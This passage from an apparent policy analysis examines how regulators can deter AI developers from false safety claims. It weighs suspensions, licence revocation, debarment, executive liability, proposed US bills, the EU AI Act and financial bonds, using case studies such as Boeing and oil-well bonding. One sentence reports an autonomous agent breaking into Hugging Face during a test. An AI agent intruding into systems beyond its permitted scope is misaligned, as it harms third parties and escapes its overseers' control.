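The threat of a suspension deters a developer only to the extent that the developer believes the regulator will impose it. If q is the chance that the regulator imposes a suspension after finding a violation, the effective penalty is a·d·q·T·π. If q is one in sixteen, a 30-day suspension that would cost OpenAI $1.6 billion deters it no more than a fine of $100 million that is certain to be imposed.

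The largest services probably have a low q. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. If losing the service cost each of them an average of only ten cents a day, users would lose $118 million a day, about twice what OpenAI would. A fine moves money from the company to the state, but a suspension destroys value, much as prison does. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should use fines to the maximum before it resorts to prison. By the same reasoning, it should use the capped fine in full before it suspends a service. Suspension also becomes politically harder as T·π grows, so the sanction becomes less believable as it becomes more severe.

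The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows both the force of the sanction and regulators' reluctance to use it. The aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

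The American grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing estimated in January 2020 that it would cost more than $18 billion. A year later Boeing settled a criminal charge that its employees had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software, which makes the case unusually close to a false safety claim. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, based on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. The estimated cost of the grounding was about 75 times the fine, though the settlement also included much larger payments to airlines and victims' families.

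The FAA grounded the MAX because it was dangerous, and would have had to do so even if Boeing had been honest. Fewer than 400 MAXs were flying, so most passengers could take another plane. Users of a suspended chatbot could move to a competitor too, but companies that have built one developer's model into their software would need time to switch. Competitors also might not have the computing capacity to take everyone at once.

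A regulator can raise q by choosing sanctions that spare existing users. It could bar the developer from signing up new customers, or order it to withdraw the newest model and leave the previous one in service. Such orders cost the developer less per day than a full suspension, but a $300 million sanction that the regulator would impose half the time deters more than a $1.6 billion sanction that it would impose one time in sixteen.

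### Losing a licence

Revoking a licence takes away all of a company's future profits from the licensed activity, which no court could collect because the company has not earned them yet. This partly solves the problem of deterring judgment-proof developers, which cannot pay full damages but may still hope to become profitable.

In March 2002, American prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees, for destroying documents about its client Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Clients began to leave before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and the court fined it $500,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not let convicted felons audit public companies, so Andersen stopped auditing them by the end of August.

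In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions were wrong. The state can refund a fine, but by then there was no firm to restore. In the running example, an honest developer could expect a false alarm about every two years. If each led to a 30-day suspension of all sales, the suspensions would cost a company of OpenAI's size about $800 million a year on average. The upper tiers therefore need stronger proof than a fine does, and that proof takes more expert time to gather.

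Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, which made it harder to impose a severe penalty on any of them. When prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG, one of the four, had sold illegal tax shelters, they accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed the firm and left only three. Licensing bodies for AI auditors could face the same problem. If only a handful of firms can examine an advanced model, revoking one firm's licence for a false report would also remove a large share of the expert hours available for other audits.

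### Exclusion from public contracts

Debarment excludes a company from government contracts. The government is acting as a customer, so it does not need the power to shut anything down. The company loses the profit on the contracts it would have won, so the penalty is small for a developer that sells mostly to consumers.

In 2013 the World Bank debarred SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, and over 100 of its affiliates for up to ten years for misconduct, including on a bridge project in Bangladesh. The Bank could do this easily because other engineers were available, but Canada's government found it much harder to exclude the company. Prosecutors had charged SNC-Lavalin over bribery in Libya, and a conviction could have excluded it from federal contracts for ten years. The prime minister's office, worried about jobs, pressed the attorney general to allow a settlement, and the ethics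 commissioner ruled in 2019 that this was improper. A subsidiary eventually pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay 280 million Canadian dollars, and the company kept its right to bid.

Debarment might be weaker still for advanced AI, because a government that relies on one developer's models for defence has few alternatives. Governments can also use procurement before any violation, by buying only models that have passed an assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the agency that does the assessing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. The institute adds that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more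 independent than building a private industry of assessors.

### Sanctions on executives

A cap on what the company owes does not protect the people who run it. The risk of losing their own money, career or freedom may also deter them more than a fine deters a company, and they cannot spread the loss across shareholders.

Clawback, which means taking back an executive's pay, cannot deter a lie by itself. Suppose an executive earns a $10 million bonus by launching on a false safety claim, and the chance of being caught is 20 per cent. Clawback would cost the executive $2 million on average, leaving an expected gain of $8 million. To cancel that gain, an executive who was caught would also have to lose at least another $40 million or face a penalty of equal weight, such as a ban from running companies or a prison sentence. Current American rules require listed companies to recover bonuses paid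 on the basis of incorrect financial accounts, but not those paid on the basis of incorrect safety claims.

Personal consequences can be mild, as they were at Boeing. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019 but kept about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. He later paid the SEC $1 million to settle charges of misleading investors about the MAX. Prosecutors charged one former Boeing pilot with deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, faced harsher penalties after false claims about its technology. The SEC barred her from running a public company for ten years, and a court sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison for defrauding investors.

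Individual guilt is hard to prove because a prosecutor must usually show what a person knew, and in a large company the person who signs a safety statement may not have run the test. Requiring a signature makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Under a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October, executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework, which is not yet a bill, would also require AI companies to hold a federal charter that must be renewed every ten years.

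### Powers to block or withdraw models

As of December 2026, the European Union has the clearest power in force to impose sanctions that a money cap does not limit. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding promises instead. These steps resemble the lower layers of the pyramid.

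A provider that refuses faces a fine, which is subject to the cap of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. If Europe supplied a fifth of the company's revenue and half of that were profit, the maximum fine would equal about 110 days of European profit. A provider that expected to sell for longer than that before the Commission acted again could find it cheaper to disobey.

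The US government has exercised similar influence without a statute. In June, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and was approving access customer by customer. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The administration completed a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result de facto licensing and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. In September the heads of the leading companies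 signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026).

Threats to use unwritten powers can be very credible. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in the year with little justification, and an official has said it would probably do so again to a company that does not cooperate. The libertarian think tank objects that no published threshold defines when a company has failed, so a government could punish a developer for its models' political opinions.

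Vague triggers also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much lying raises a developer's chance of a sanction. If a liar faces a 20 per cent chance of a $1.6 billion suspension and an honest company faces none, lying costs $320 million on average. If vague triggers give an honest company that has annoyed the government a 15 per cent chance of the same suspension, lying costs only $80 million more than honesty.

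Several proposals in Congress would put such powers into law.

| Proposal | Status | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order to halt a model |
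| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee since July 2026 | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR, by Senator Adam Schiff, would turn the administration's informal approvals into a full licensing system, with verification by independent organisations. SAFE AI would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, make models meet government standards, and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026)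 also includes civil penalties, and one of the legislation's three sponsors is a Republican. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

The July version of FRONTIER sets out the most detailed procedure, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last up to 90 days, and be renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These safeguards would reduce the risk of repeating the Andersen case. A 90-day order that stopped all of OpenAI's sales would cost it about $4.9 billion on the assumption used above.

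But the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and could not issue one merely because a developer had lied. A false claim about a model that posed no imminent catastrophe would bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Kill Switch Act's trigger is also narrower than the timing of the bill suggests. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model.

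The daily fines for defying these orders are also lower than the profit from defiance, unless a court counts many violations at once. FRONTIER's July version sets a maximum of $10 million per violation per day, and the Kill Switch Act $20 million a day, while OpenAI is assumed to earn $54 million on a day's sales. FRONTIER therefore depends on its criminal penalty for wilful violation.

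## Bonds and escrow: money posted in advance

If a developer earns more by defying an order than it pays in daily fines, it can keep selling while the authorities pursue it. With a bond, the developer hands over money before it files its claims and gets it back only if nobody establishes a violation. Such bonds have only been proposed for AI developers, so the evidence on how they work comes mainly from oil drilling and from computer networks that hold deposits automatically.

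### How large a bond must be

If a developer that is caught pays the capped fine L and also loses its bond B, a false claim does not pay when

a·d·(L + B) ≥ g.

The smallest bond that deters a false claim is therefore g/(a·d) − L. Even if the regulator checks all 200 claims, the fine alone can deter only false claims worth up to $80 million. If the regulator checks a quarter of them, it catches a given lie 20 per cent of the time, so the developer must stand to lose $400 million to be deterred from an $80 million lie. The fine accounts for $100 million of that, so the bond must be at least $300 million. With that bond, the regulator needs 2,000 expert hours a year instead of 8,000.

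Posting a bond ties up the developer's money. Small oil companies that have to post cash can face a cost of capital of 10 per cent a year or more. If the developer's cost of capital is also 10 per cent, and the deposit earns 4 per cent in government debt, a $300 million bond costs it $18 million a year. The developer bears this annual cost whether or not it lies, so the cost does not deter lying.

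| Audit rate | Expert hours a year | Smallest bond | Yearly cost of the bond | Added cost per expert hour saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 8,000 | None | None | – |
| 50 per cent | 4,000 | $100 million | $6 million | $1,500 |
| 25 per cent | 2,000 | $300 million | $18 million | $6,000 |
| 10 per cent | 800 | $900 million | $54 million | $30,000 |
| 5 per cent | 400 | $1.9 billion | $114 million | $150,000 |

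A bond thus makes Becker's trade of larger penalties for less detection possible again, but at a rising price. A larger fine costs nothing until somebody breaks the rule, whereas a larger bond costs every honest developer money every year. Each halving of the audit rate doubles the total the developer must stand to lose and saves half as many hours as the halving before it. A regulator that cannot find experts might think the bond worthwhile at $6,000 per hour saved, but at $150,000 it would do better to train more experts.

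Honest developers also bear the risk of false alarms. Let r be the developer's cost of capital, i the interest the deposit earns, and e the chance that a check condemns a true claim and the appeal fails to correct the mistake. An honest developer takes part only if its yearly profit from the activity that requires the bond, V, covers both costs:

V ≥ (r − i)·B + N·a·e·(L + B).

If one check in a hundred wrongly finds a true claim false and there is no appeal, a developer that faces 50 checks a year would lose an average of $200 million a year to false alarms, assuming it replaces the bond each time. The $18 million cost of tying up the money brings the total to $218 million. An appeal that corrects nine mistakes in ten cuts the total to $38 million, so a reliable appeal is worth far more to an honest developer than a better interest rate. A company of OpenAI's size, at the $54 million a day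 assumed earlier, would earn $218 million in about four days. A start-up with a profit of $30 million a year would leave the market with or without the appeal.

### From posting to release

The regulator has to set the bond before it knows what the developer will claim, so it bases the amount on the most profitable lie it expects. It can also adjust the amount for each company. The US Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, can demand a larger bond from an operator with a history of violations, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). Utah now requires larger bonds from companies that own many wells at risk of abandonment, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

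The company then posts the bond. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil industry, accepts a cash deposit, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or a bond from a registered surety company. On the Texas bond form, the operator and the surety both promise to pay the state. Letters of credit and surety bonds put a third party's money at risk, whereas the $300 million here is the developer's own cash.

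An independent bank or trustee should hold the money a developer posts. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but it let financially strong companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay without setting anything aside. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding.

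The bond agreement has to define the triggering event in advance. Here, the trigger could be an auditor's report that a randomly selected claim was materially false when the developer filed it. A panel separate from both the auditor and the holder then hears the developer and makes a finding.

The money stays in escrow while the developer appeals. If the appeal takes two years, the regulator must decide whether the developer has to post a second bond to keep selling. Requiring one would leave a wrongly accused developer with $600 million tied up, at a cost of $36 million a year. Without one, the disputed $300 million would be the only bond behind all other claims against the developer.

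When a finding is upheld on appeal, the panel tells the holder to pay out some or all of the money. Nobody has to trace the developer's assets or win a collection case. If the developer is bankrupt and the agreement is properly drafted, its other creditors cannot reach the deposit first.

If no finding is pending when the holding period ends, the holder should return the money without needing anyone's approval. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 12 systems and standards through which software agents hire and pay one another. In two of them, an evaluator decides whether to accept the work, and an honest worker has no guaranteed way to get paid if the evaluator refuses to decide. An AI regulator with too few experts could easily leave a developer's case undecided too.

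The length of the holding period is a compromise. Davis (2015) points out that a gas producer may no longer exist by the time anyone understands the damage it caused. A longer period covers more lies that surface late, but each extra year of holding a $300 million bond costs the developer another $18 million.

### When a bond raises the penalty

If a single cap covers everything a developer can lose for one violation, the condition goes back to a·d·L ≥ g, however large the bond is. For example, if a court decided that California's $1 million maximum also covered forfeiture, a regulator holding $300 million could keep only $1 million and would have to return the rest. The bond would then add no deterrence for a developer that could already pay the fine.

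Forfeiting a bond raises the penalty for such a developer only if the forfeiture is legally separate from the capped fine. A legislature could make the bond a condition of selling advanced models and state that losing it does not count towards the maximum. But a legislature willing to do that could instead raise the maximum fine to $400 million, which would deter a solvent developer equally well without tying up money. The separate bond is better only if higher fines are politically impossible, or if collecting them would be slow or uncertain.

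Judges can still review the payment if it is called a forfeiture. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the US Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country, because forfeiting the full amount would have been grossly disproportionate to the offence. A regulator would have to persuade judges that a developer posting a bond in order to sell its models is in a different position from that traveller. A bond required only by a contract with a customer could also fail under the penalty doctrine.

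A bond also secures money that would otherwise be gone by the time the regulator finds a violation. Suppose a start-up has $150 million in January and spends $10 million a month on computing. If the regulator catches it lying 11 months later, it has $40 million left and cannot pay a $100 million fine. Had it posted $100 million in January, the regulator could collect the full fine, even if one cap covered both the fine and the bond. But the start-up would have had only $50 million to spend and would have run out of cash in June.

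A developer posting its own money cannot put more at risk than it has at the time. If it has $350 million, no combination of bond and fine can cost it $400 million. If Trout is right that inability to pay is not the main reason the leading AI companies take too little care, a bond would change their conduct mainly because it is legally separate from the liability cap, while for start-ups its main effect would be to keep the money available.

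### Deposits from workers and polluters

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) examines how to deter officials from taking bribes. Suppose an officer can take a $10,000 bribe and gets caught one time in ten. To be deterred, the officer must stand to lose at least $100,000 if caught. The government can arrange this by paying more than the officer could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal means losing the higher wages. Becker and Stigler note that the government can recover the cost of these wages by charging recruits an entrance fee. The fee works as a bond, because an honest officer gets it back over the years as higher pay, while one dismissed for corruption loses whatever has not been repaid. For AI developers, a profitable licence that a regulator can revoke deters in the same way as the high wages, and a deposit resembles the entrance fee.

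The theory seems to imply that employers should take large deposits and hardly monitor their staff, but explicit deposits are extremely rare in employment contracts. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites a 1988 estimate that employee theft cost American businesses $15 billion to $25 billion a year, so trust in employees does not explain why deposits are rare. Lin (2004) reviews two explanations that also matter for AI. One is that the necessary deposit may exceed what the worker owns. The other is that some employers are more likely to go bankrupt than others, and a worker has good reason not to hand savings to a company that might fail. Having an independent party hold the deposit protects it if the employer fails, but does not help a worker who cannot raise the money.

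Environmental economists adapted the idea to new technologies, starting from a fee that economists proposed in the early 1970s for users of harmful materials. A user would pay in advance for the damage the material would do if disposed of in the worst possible way, and would get the money back for disposing of it properly. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, asked how to set such a bond for an activity so new that there are no records from which to estimate the risk.

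Perrings divides the bond into two parts. One covers the expected cost of effects that are already understood, and the other covers the worst loss the authority finds believable among the effects that are not. The second part depends on how surprised the authority would be by an outcome, which is different from its probability. In Perrings' example, the Chernobyl accident may not have changed the calculated chance of a meltdown at similar reactors, but it made a meltdown much easier to believe.

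The authority revises the bond as evidence arrives, which gives the company a reason to do research. Suppose a regulator requires a $2 billion bond for a new AI model because it finds it plausible that the model would help someone make a pathogen. If tests persuade the regulator to reduce the bond to $500 million, the developer saves $90 million a year on the cost of tying up money, so it will pay for any tests that cost less than they are likely to save. Perrings would also spend the interest on public research. At 4 per cent, a $300 million bond earns $12 million a year. That would pay for 24,000 hours of expert checking at $500 an hour, 12 times what the regulator needs to audit a quarter of the claims, though more money does not guarantee enough qualified experts. The developer's cost would rise from $18 million to $30 million a year because it would no longer receive the interest.

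This design has a serious weakness when the developer supplies the evidence. A false test result that reduced the bond by $1.5 billion would also save the developer $90 million a year, giving it a new reason to lie. The regulator would have to audit the tests that set the bond amount at least as carefully as the claims the bond was meant to secure.

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), Costanza and Perrings proposed bonds as an alternative to rules that they thought led to legal confrontation, obfuscation and government intrusion into companies' inner workings. For AI, a bond would remove little of that intrusion. An oil regulator can see whether a company plugged its well, but an AI regulator would need access to a developer's internal records to find out whether a safety test happened as described.

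*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991 working paper; journal article 1993) uses research on workers' deposits to identify obstacles to environmental bonds, including moral hazard (the temptation to exploit an arrangement at someone else's expense), the difficulty of raising the cash, and legal restrictions. Its main example is pollution that washes off farmland, which is hard to trace to a particular farm. A false safety claim that has harmed nobody is similarly hard to detect, and a bond does not make it easier to detect.

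They also considered other workplace incentives, including trust funds and wages that rise over time. A regulator could similarly let a developer build up its bond out of revenue, much as some computing networks hold back several days of a worker's earnings. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that set aside 10 per cent would need five years to accumulate $300 million. During the first year or two it would have little to lose, and it may be most desperate to launch in those years.

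Lawyers who work with bonds are more cautious than Perrings about using them for uncertain risks. Early, in *Bond What You Know and Insure What You Don’t*, recommends surety bonds for relatively certain risks and insurance for uncertain ones that may take a long time to appear. Part of the disagreement is about what bonds are for. Perrings wants to make companies investigate, and uncertain risks are the ones most worth investigating. A bond meant mainly to pay for a clean-up needs an amount that can be calculated. A false claim fits Early's category better than an AI catastrophe does, because the regulator can describe the violation in advance and estimate how much the developer would gain from it.

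### What happened in the oilfields

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to seal, or plug, it, or it may contaminate groundwater and leak methane. The United States has about 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well. Because a small company can collect the profits from a well and go bankrupt before plugging it, regulators ask for a bond.

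Until 2001, an oil company in Texas could avoid posting a bond by paying a fee of 3 per cent of the bond's face value or by pledging personal property. That year the Texas Legislature abolished the property option immediately, raised the fee to 12.5 per cent, and ended the fee option from September 2004. On a $50,000 bond, the fee would have risen from $1,500 to $6,250.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next using the state's administrative records from 1997 to 2006 (dates from the online appendix). Companies came under the new rule when they renewed their licences, starting in March 2002, so it reached them in different months. This helps separate the effect of the rule from that of the oil price, which changes for everyone at the same time.

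Small drillers had noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules in the two years after the law than in the two years before it, while large drillers' violations showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Better practices were only part of the reason. Many small companies also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Boomhower also found a fall in high-cost production whose harm to society may have exceeded its benefit.

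This is the best evidence that required security changes conduct, and the contrast between small and large drillers fits the theory. Large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused, so the rule put little more of their money at risk. By the same logic, a bond that only secured a capped fine would have no effect on Alphabet, which could already pay the fine. In UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, Boomhower calls such policies an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries.

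The Texas case is limited evidence about deposits from AI developers, for two reasons. Drillers mostly dealt with insurers, which charged more to companies with bad records, so some of the effect came from the insurers' judgement of risk and not from a company's fear of losing its own cash. The violations were also physical, so an inspector could find them at a well, and Texas did not have to hire anyone to settle disputes over whether a claim was true.

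Elsewhere, regulators have often set bonds too low. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, puts the average federal bond at $2,122 per well, or 3 per cent of the clean-up cost of about $71,000. Recent rules raised the minimums, to $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, but a current proposal would return them to levels from the 1950s and 1960s. In the running example, 3 per cent of the necessary bond would be $9 million. With that bond and the $100 million fine, the regulator would have to audit 92 per cent of the claims to deter an $80 million lie. An industry that can persuade a legislature to keep fines low may be able to keep bonds low too.

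The economist James Boyd reviewed American rules on financial security for environmental damage and concluded that they significantly improve cost recovery and deterrence, even though many of them are badly designed. One weakness is that companies can sell their obligations. In a 2026 working paper, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman study how transfers of wells between companies affect clean-up. An AI regulator would likewise have to demand a new bond from any affiliate that took over a developer's risky model.

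### Deposits that software forfeits

Some computer networks carry out every step of a bond automatically. On these networks, the deposit is called a stake and its forfeiture is called slashing. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for customers who pay a stranger to run an AI model and want to be sure the stranger did not secretly substitute a smaller, cheaper one.

The provider posts a deposit with its answer. If nobody objects within a set time, the software pays the provider and the matter is closed. A challenger who gets a different answer can post a deposit and start a dispute. The two sides then divide the computation into ever smaller parts until they disagree about a single operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A mathematical check or a vote by a small committee settles the dispute, and the software takes money from the loser. Successful challengers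 and committee members receive shares of the money taken from a cheating provider.

The system also allows for honest providers losing their deposits by mistake. The amount at stake must exceed

(saving from cheating) / (chance of catching a cheat − chance of condemning an honest provider).

Suppose cheating saves a provider 80 cents per job and the system catches one cheat in 20. A $16 stake is enough to deter cheating if the system never penalizes honest providers. If it wrongly penalizes one honest provider in 100, the stake has to exceed $20. Honest providers must also earn an extra 20 cents per job to make up for the risk, or they will not take part.

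Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in tests on 1,000 honest runs. Their method can be this reliable because anyone with a suitable computer and access to the model can repeat the work. It could help a regulator confirm that a developer ran a test on a particular model, but an expert would still have to judge whether the test was sensible.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, simulated the trade-off between the size of the stake and the audit rate, for a system that divides the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who contributed to them. The companies that do the computing post stakes and face random audits. Suppose their costs are 60 per cent of revenue, cheating saves 80 per cent of those costs, and a cheat who is caught loses the payment and the whole stake. With audits of 10 per cent of jobs, the stake must be at least

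(0.6 × 0.8) / 0.10 − 1 = 3.8 times the revenue from a job.

The researchers then let the costs and savings vary at random in 50,000 simulated cases. They recommend a stake of seven times revenue, which deterred cheating in more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. In a second simulation, which assumes somewhat less effective audits, the same stake was enough in about 96 per cent. A stake of three times revenue was enough in only about 15 per cent.

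Shi and colleagues report that below a 5 per cent audit rate, even a stake of 15 times revenue, the largest they tried, could not make the system 99 per cent safe, and they call this region ungovernable. Their formula contains no such limit, so a larger stake would have worked for anyone able to post it. The real limit is how much money the participants have, a limit that employers and environmental economists had already encountered.

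They also simulated 100 computing companies that learned from experience over 500 rounds. Without audits or stakes, only 1.2 per cent of choices ended up honest. Auditing every job raised this to 98.8 per cent. Stakes combined with audits of 10 per cent of jobs raised it to 89.1 per cent, and adding a reputation score that reduced the future earnings of companies that failed audits raised it further, to 95.7 per cent. The reputation score had the same effect as increasing the audit rate from 10 to about 14 per cent. Because the simulated companies learned by trial and error, they learned less from rare penalties than the formula would suggest, as did the language models that Wang and colleagues trained.

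### Wrongful forfeiture, and who keeps the money

False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest developer can lose its bond too. Under the reasoning in *TAO*, the running example's condition becomes a·(d − e)·(L + B) ≥ g. If one check in a hundred ends in a wrongful forfeiture, the necessary bond rises only from $300 million to about $305 million. The greater cost is in the participation condition, where a developer that never lies loses $200 million a year.

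Large bonds also make honest companies willing to settle false accusations. Suppose a developer knows that its claim was true, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the panel will wrongly rule against it. Its expected loss is $40 million, so it would rather pay $30 million to settle. An unscrupulous official could exploit this by threatening honest developers. Once honest companies expect to pay too, they have less reason to be honest.

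The temptation to find a violation is strongest when the regulator keeps the forfeited bond. Fifty checks a year at $20,000 each cost the regulator $1 million, so one forfeited bond of $300 million would pay for 300 years of checks. Even a scrupulous agency might then find it hard to judge close cases fairly, and developers would suspect it of bias.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a "burnable" bond for companies that deploy AI agents, which can be destroyed instead of paid to someone. If the bond is destroyed, nobody profits from the forfeiture, but victims get nothing from it either. Their scheme also lets the company challenge a finding of harm, and separates the question of what the agent did from whether it was harmful. The size of the bond signals the company's confidence, since a company that expects trouble will be reluctant to post a large one.

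The same proposal caps a company's liability if it stays within the limits its community of stakeholders has approved. The bond therefore partly replaces liability, so L and B cannot simply be added together. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme, which they intend for agents whose effects can be undone and fall on a definable group of people.

Paying forfeited money into the state's general budget wastes less than destroying it and still keeps it from the people who decide whether the developer lied. But a regulator that gains nothing from catching a lie may stop looking, as in Tsebelis's inspection game. Paying auditors for each completed check avoids this without giving them a reason to find against the developer.

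The opposite danger is that auditors find too little. A developer facing a $400 million loss could offer an auditor a large bribe to overlook a false claim, which is the kind of problem Becker and Stigler were trying to solve. If an auditor could take a $5 million bribe with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the auditor would have to stand to lose $50 million to be deterred. Few individuals could post a bond that large. Assigning two auditors who do not know each other's identity would require less money but double the expert hours.

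### Small developers and vague triggers

Bonds are harder on small companies, which have less capital and pay more for it. When a company buys its bond from an insurer, the price includes the cost of assessing the company as well as the insurer's expected losses, so the requirement can drive out companies that would have operated safely and at a profit. In Texas, some of the companies that left were the worst polluters, and larger competitors took over most of their output. Advanced AI has far fewer developers, so each exit would reduce competition more.

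Scaling the bond to the gain from a false claim would avoid much of this. If that gain is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, a developer with revenue of $500 million gains $1 million. At an audit rate of 25 per cent, a $5 million fine is enough and no bond is necessary, provided the company can pay. Estimating the gain from revenue fails for a start-up whose revenue is small but whose value depends on its next model, because a false claim that helps it raise $1 billion from investors may be worth far more than its sales. A model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue either.

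Disputes over triggers have already arisen in the oil industry. When New Mexico considered new bonding rules, Emerick (2025) warned in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* that unclear definitions could become "open-ended triggers" that extended companies' obligations beyond what the law allowed. He also questioned whether bond issuers would find the proposals practical. An AI developer has the same objection to unclear definitions if it may lose $300 million for a "misleading" description of a test, because experts can honestly disagree about what is misleading.

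Sun and colleagues distinguish tasks with a checkable standard of success from tasks that require judgement. They found that even with escrow, approval was often weak evidence that the work was good. Of the 12 systems they examined, seven ensured that approved work met the agreed requirements only under additional conditions, and five did not ensure this at all. An escrow holder can follow its instructions perfectly and still pay the wrong party if the finding behind those instructions is unreliable.

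A regulator could therefore limit forfeiture to facts that it can check against records, such as whether the developer ran a test for the number of hours it reported, on the model it released, and obtained the score it published. This would reduce both false alarms and the expert time each finding takes. But developers would then exaggerate in statements that the trigger did not cover. A developer could report every score accurately and still choose a test that its model was sure to pass. The regulator could prescribe which tests developers must report and in what form, but it would need experts to write those requirements and revise them as models improved.

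## Putting other people's money at risk

A developer can post only the money it has, so a bond large enough to deter a start-up may also put it out of business. A third party with more capital could guarantee payment instead. The state or the victims could then collect from it, but the developer has a reason to behave only if it bears part of the cost itself.

A surety is a company, usually an insurer, that promises to pay if its client breaks an obligation, and then claims the money back from the client. The start-up that has $150 million in January and spends $10 million a month has to secure $100 million. If a surety makes the promise, the start-up keeps its cash. When the regulator catches it lying 11 months later, the surety pays the full $100 million but can recover only the $40 million that the start-up has left. At an audit rate of 25 per cent, the start-up's expected loss from a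 lie is $8 million. The state would also collect $100 million from a deposit, but the start-up's expected loss would then be $20 million, which is enough to deter the lie because it equals the gain from a false claim in the running example.

For a developer that can repay, a surety is a cheaper way to post a bond. If the surety charged 2 per cent a year, the $300 million bond that cuts the expert workload from 8,000 hours to 2,000 would cost $6 million a year instead of $18 million. The developer would still lose the full $300 million after a finding, because it would have to reimburse the surety. A surety that doubts its client can refuse to sign or ask for collateral, in which case the developer has to put up a deposit again.

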